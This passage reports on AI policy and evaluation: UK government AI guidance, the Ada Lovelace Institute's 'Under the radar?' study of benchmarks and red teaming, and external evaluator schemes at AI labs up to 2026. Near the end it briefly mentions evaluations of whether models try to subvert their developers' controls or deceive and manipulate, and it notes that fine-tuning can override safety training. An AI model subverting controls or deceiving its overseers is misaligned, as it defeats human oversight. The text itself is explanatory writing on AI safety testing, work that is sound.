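The UK government published fuller guidance, the *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, in January 2024. Jones described this and separate advice for London councils as "a strong starting point". Jones also mentioned that the Government Digital Service had tried a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, with some good results and some problems with accuracy and reliability.

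The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) replaced the framework in February 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) describes it as guidance on using AI safely and effectively, and says AI could cut costs and improve services. According to Government Transformation's *Government launches AI playbook to drive digital transformation*, the playbook covers bias, accountability, human oversight and how to choose suppliers responsibly. Its examples include GOV.UK Chat, an experimental assistant for users of the government's website. Officials from across government share their experience of AI at monthly meetings, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards*.

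This overlaps with much of what Ada recommended on procurement, oversight, experiments and shared learning. The overlap does not show that Ada caused it, because the government had already promised to review its June 2023 guidance after six months and many other people were giving similar advice. These accounts of the Playbook also do not mention compulsory independent audits, and guidance is in any case much weaker than the requirement Jones had proposed.

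There is less evidence about results. Whittaker's *Strengthening AI Foundations in the Public Sector* summarises a May 2025 post in which Ada said that nobody had a comprehensive view of where AI was working in public services. Ada called for a "What Works Centre" to collect the evidence. The government promised "a step change" in investment in its 2025 Spending Review. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* covers a later Ada briefing, which found that estimates of AI's benefits were already influencing spending and workforce plans. These estimates often left out service quality, staff wellbeing and the cost of introducing the tools. A department that counts the time saved in drafting letters, for example, also needs to count the time spent checking them.

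## Testing foundation models: the report "Under the radar?"

In 2023, Jones proposed that independent auditors examine foundation models before the government used them, but there were no accepted standards for such audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) studies the tests available a year later and how far regulators could rely on them.

Jones wrote "Under the radar?" with Mahi Hardalupas, a researcher at Ada, and William Agnew, the technical consultant. Andrew Strait made substantive contributions. In an August 2024 podcast for Lawfare, *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024), Jones said that Agnew had more of a computer science background and could deal with the detailed technical questions.

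BRAID, a British programme on responsible AI, and a research programme at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport funded the report. The department's programme paid through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which supplied the initial hypotheses and specified the outputs it wanted. The findings do not represent the department's views.

The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts. The study's summary dates the interviews to January–April 2024, but its methodology chapter gives December 2023 to February 2024. Four interviewees worked for companies that develop foundation models, four worked for independent evaluators, and six were academics. The other two were a consultant and someone at a government body. The interviewees disagreed about what "evaluation" meant. Some meant only tests of the model itself, while others included its effects on users and society. Jones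 and the other authors used the broader meaning, but most of the tests they found were of the model itself, mainly benchmarks and red teaming.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of marking. The evaluator puts each question to the model, compares the reply with the answer key and calculates a score, so models that took the same test can be ranked. MMLU, a popular benchmark at the time, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Some benchmarks test for bias instead of knowledge. In one, the evaluator tells the model that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, asks which of them was the secretary, and compares the probabilities of the two answers. Unequal probabilities suggest bias, but the model may still be biased if they are equal.

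Interviewees liked benchmarks because many can be run automatically and the scores are easy to compare. But a score can be too high if the test questions were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. For example, if a model can work out 60 per cent of the questions in a 1,000-question benchmark and has memorised the answers to 300 of them, it will get those 300 right along with 420 of the other 700. It will score 72 per cent on the benchmark, but only 60 per cent on a customer's new questions of the same kind. Developers may not intend this, because training data can run to trillions of words and is hard to check in full.

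Scores also depend on wording, because a slight change to a question can produce a very different answer. Two evaluators may therefore get different results from the same model and benchmark. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that outside researchers sometimes reported lower scores than a model's developer. Some developers had used unusual prompts, and many had not published enough detail for others to repeat the test.

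A developer can also choose which results to publish. Even developers who don't intend to mislead often use benchmarks that became standard for incidental reasons. OpenAI used HellaSwag and MMLU for GPT-3, and others followed so that their results would be comparable. If regulators required models to pass a known test, companies would have a stronger reason to build models that passed it without being any safer. Jones and his co-authors compared this to Volkswagen's fitting of 11 million vehicles with software that cheated on emissions tests. Regulators can keep their questions secret, as the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) did with some of its methods, but then the public cannot check whether the test is any good.

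### Red teaming and modified models

Red teaming comes from computer security. A red team decides what harm to look for and who might want to cause it, then writes prompts to elicit it, changing tactics according to the model's replies. In a Royal Society exercise, for example, 40 postgraduate students played characters such as a profiteer or an "attention hacker" and tried to make a model produce scientific disinformation. Red teaming is closer to how people use chatbots than a list of unconnected questions is.

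A successful attack proves there is a flaw, but a team may fail to find one only because it ran out of time or ideas. If a harmful reply turns up at random in one conversation in 1,000, a team that holds 500 conversations has about a 61 per cent chance of missing it. A million conversations with the public would produce about a thousand such replies. Interviewees doubted that most exercises were large enough for statistically significant results, and without common methods, different teams' findings were hard to compare.

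Larger red-teaming exercises are expensive, and in some subjects only a few people in the world have the expertise. The work can also expose testers to distressing material. Red teaming works better for some harms than others. A team testing whether a model will help with weapons knows roughly what a dangerous answer would contain, but discrimination takes many forms, and a team may overlook those its members have never experienced. Other AI models can write the attacks or mark the replies more cheaply, but one independent evaluator thought automated tests were shallower, and there was some evidence that models favour their own output when marking.

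The results of both kinds of test apply only to the version the evaluator examined. Customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited evidence that fine-tuning can easily override a model's safety training, and its effects are hard to predict. A recruitment company that fine-tunes a model on old job applications therefore cannot assume that the developer's bias results still hold. Products also differ from the underlying model because they add filters and tools such as web search. A filter may block a dangerous answer the model would otherwise give, and a tool may let the model do things it could not do during the test.

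### From a score to a decision

In the Lawfare interview, Jones discussed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security. A high score shows that a model has stored relevant facts, but not whether a person could use them to cause mass casualties, which would also require materials and practical skill. "I just don't think we have that knowledge at all," Jones told Frazier and colleagues.

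Jones proposed comparing models' test results from before release with reports of what happened afterwards. If models with high scores were later involved in more attempts at misuse, that would be some evidence that the scores predict misuse. This comparison requires post-market monitoring (tracking a product's effects after release) and a system for reporting incidents, and in 2024 there was not enough history to make it. Experiments can provide some evidence sooner. The research organisation RAND had run a randomised trial on whether a model helped people plan a biological attack more than the internet alone did. Such a trial gives much better evidence than a quiz, although it tests only planning, not the ability to carry out an attack.

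Jones and the other authors ranked three ways in which regulators might use evaluations, starting with the most practical:

1. To explore risks. A regulator with no particular suspicion can test a new model to see which dangers deserve attention, and combine the results with other evidence.
2. To investigate a particular model. Jones's example was ChatGPT in May 2024. A regulator worried about recruitment could give it CVs with different names and compare its comments. Jones thought tests for this were already good enough, provided the regulator had a specific concern.
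3. To approve a release. Here a model would have to pass before the developer could sell it or offer it to the public.

Jones said of the third, "We are definitely not there." Most interviewees agreed that an evaluation can show a model is unsafe but cannot prove it is safe. Nobody knew how to turn a tolerable level of risk into a pass mark, which is partly a political question. Companies and academics told the researchers they would love regulators to say which tests regulators needed. Without that guidance, they would keep building tests for their own purposes.

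One independent evaluator suggested copying aviation, where certification covers a specific type of aircraft rather than everything that flies. That would make it easier to approve a product with a settled purpose, such as a tool for sorting CVs. It would help less with the foundation model the product is built on, which may be used in hundreds of others.

### Voluntary tests, evaluators and the public

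In Britain and the United States, companies could choose whether to give the government's testers access. Jones told Frazier and colleagues that this voluntary system penalised the firms that took part. If a company submits its model and the testers publish its faults, the company looks bad even if its rivals' models have the same faults. Jones also thought companies had some legitimate reasons to withhold access, since a leak of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could cost its developer a great deal.

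Jones did not expect governments to pay for and run every evaluation in the long term, and wanted a market of certified third-party evaluators. Small developers could not easily tell good evaluations from "snake oil", and certification would help them choose. Customers could also see who had tested a product and whether that tester was certified. But even certified evaluators would have a conflict of interest if they depended on repeat business, because they would have a reason to soften their findings. Some interviewees feared that companies would choose whichever evaluator they expected to be most lenient.

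The researchers also asked almost every interviewee whether they involved affected communities in their evaluations, and Jones said that "basically everyone said no". Jones wanted people from these communities to join red teams and help decide which risks to test for and how much risk is acceptable. Several interviewees agreed in principle, but somebody has to pay the participants, and it is hard to identify who is affected by a general ability such as cooperation. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned that people could be exploited if they give their time wrongly believing that their findings will lead a company to change or withdraw a harmful model.

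### Recommendations and limits

Jones and his co-authors wanted regulators to state what they needed to know and to support tests for particular uses, such as healthcare. They also called for public funding for the science of evaluation, more public participation, and certification of outside evaluators, with guaranteed access to models, data and company information. They treated evaluation as one layer of protection alongside binding codes of practice, audits, incident reports and post-market monitoring, so that one layer might catch problems another missed.

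They also recommended giving regulators the power to block unsafe releases, which ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* highlighted. This can be consistent with saying that tests were not ready to approve a release. If a test can reveal danger but cannot prove safety, a bad result may justify blocking a model even though a good result does not justify certifying it. The regulator would still have to decide which results are bad enough to justify a block, and a faulty test could hold up a harmless model, so it would be sensible to investigate further before blocking anything.

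Companies had few reasons to delay releases voluntarily. Jones praised OpenAI for withholding a voice-cloning system that criminals could have used to impersonate people's relatives, but expected such restraint to become rarer as companies tried to recover the cost of training. According to The Catalyst's *Many safety evaluations for AI models have significant limitations*, he also said that the leading labs were releasing models faster than the labs or society could ensure the models were safe.

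Sixteen interviews are enough to find the main problems in a small field, but not to measure how common each one is. The study identifies interviewees only by code and type of employer, so readers cannot judge their experience or interests. Only one interviewee, who worked at an AI developer, made the most serious accusation, that some companies avoided evaluations so that nobody could hold them responsible for flaws. Jones called the study "just a snapshot" and said in August 2024, a month after publication, that parts of it were essentially out of date.

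Later research supports the report's criticism of benchmarks. Booth's *Experts find flaws in hundreds of tests that check AI safety and effectiveness* describes a review in which computer scientists from AISI and several universities examined more than 440 benchmarks. They found that almost all had a weakness in at least one area, and that some scores might be "irrelevant or even misleading".

Regulators still have reason to use imperfect tests while better ones are developed. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls evaluations the best tool available for understanding potential risks. Companies will release models in the meantime, and a regulator that ignores imperfect tests will know less about those models. Jones also told Frazier and colleagues that evaluations were necessary, but he saw a danger that a company might pass four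 tests and announce that its product was fine. Imperfect tests are therefore most useful when a bad result leads to action and nobody treats a good one as proof of safety.

### Developments since 2024

Jones expected the European Union to go furthest in making tests compulsory. Its AI Act already required developers to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models for "systemic risks", and a code of practice was to set out the details. Jones thought the code would be ready around April 2025 and would probably involve some outside assessment. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified one. This eases the problem of one company volunteering alone, but does less about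 conflicts of interest, because the company generally chooses the evaluator.

British testing still depends on companies' consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Companies that volunteer for testing risk exposing faults that their competitors can keep hidden. Assessing several companies together can reduce this disadvantage. The American nonprofit METR did so in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which provided its most capable internal models. A company can still avoid having its faults exposed by not taking part.

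In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this access was needed because evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release, but a model can cause serious harm earlier, while the company is using it internally. Using evaluations to approve models for sale, which Jones had thought was the furthest off of their uses, would come too late to prevent that harm.

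Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

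When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about this, Anthropic refused to supply the redacted material. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The arrangement largely solves the evaluator's problem of access, but everyone else still has to trust the evaluator.

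OpenAI's scheme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. That review is relevant to the 2024 worry about companies choosing their own tests, because it lets an outsider ask what those tests miss.

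Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Jones had complained of the same lack of standards two years earlier.

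The financial conflict of interest also remains. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thought pooled or government funding would be better. The new evaluators are technical specialists who answer questions about models and company practices. They can tell the public more about the risks, but they do not give the people who might be harmed a say in how much risk is acceptable.
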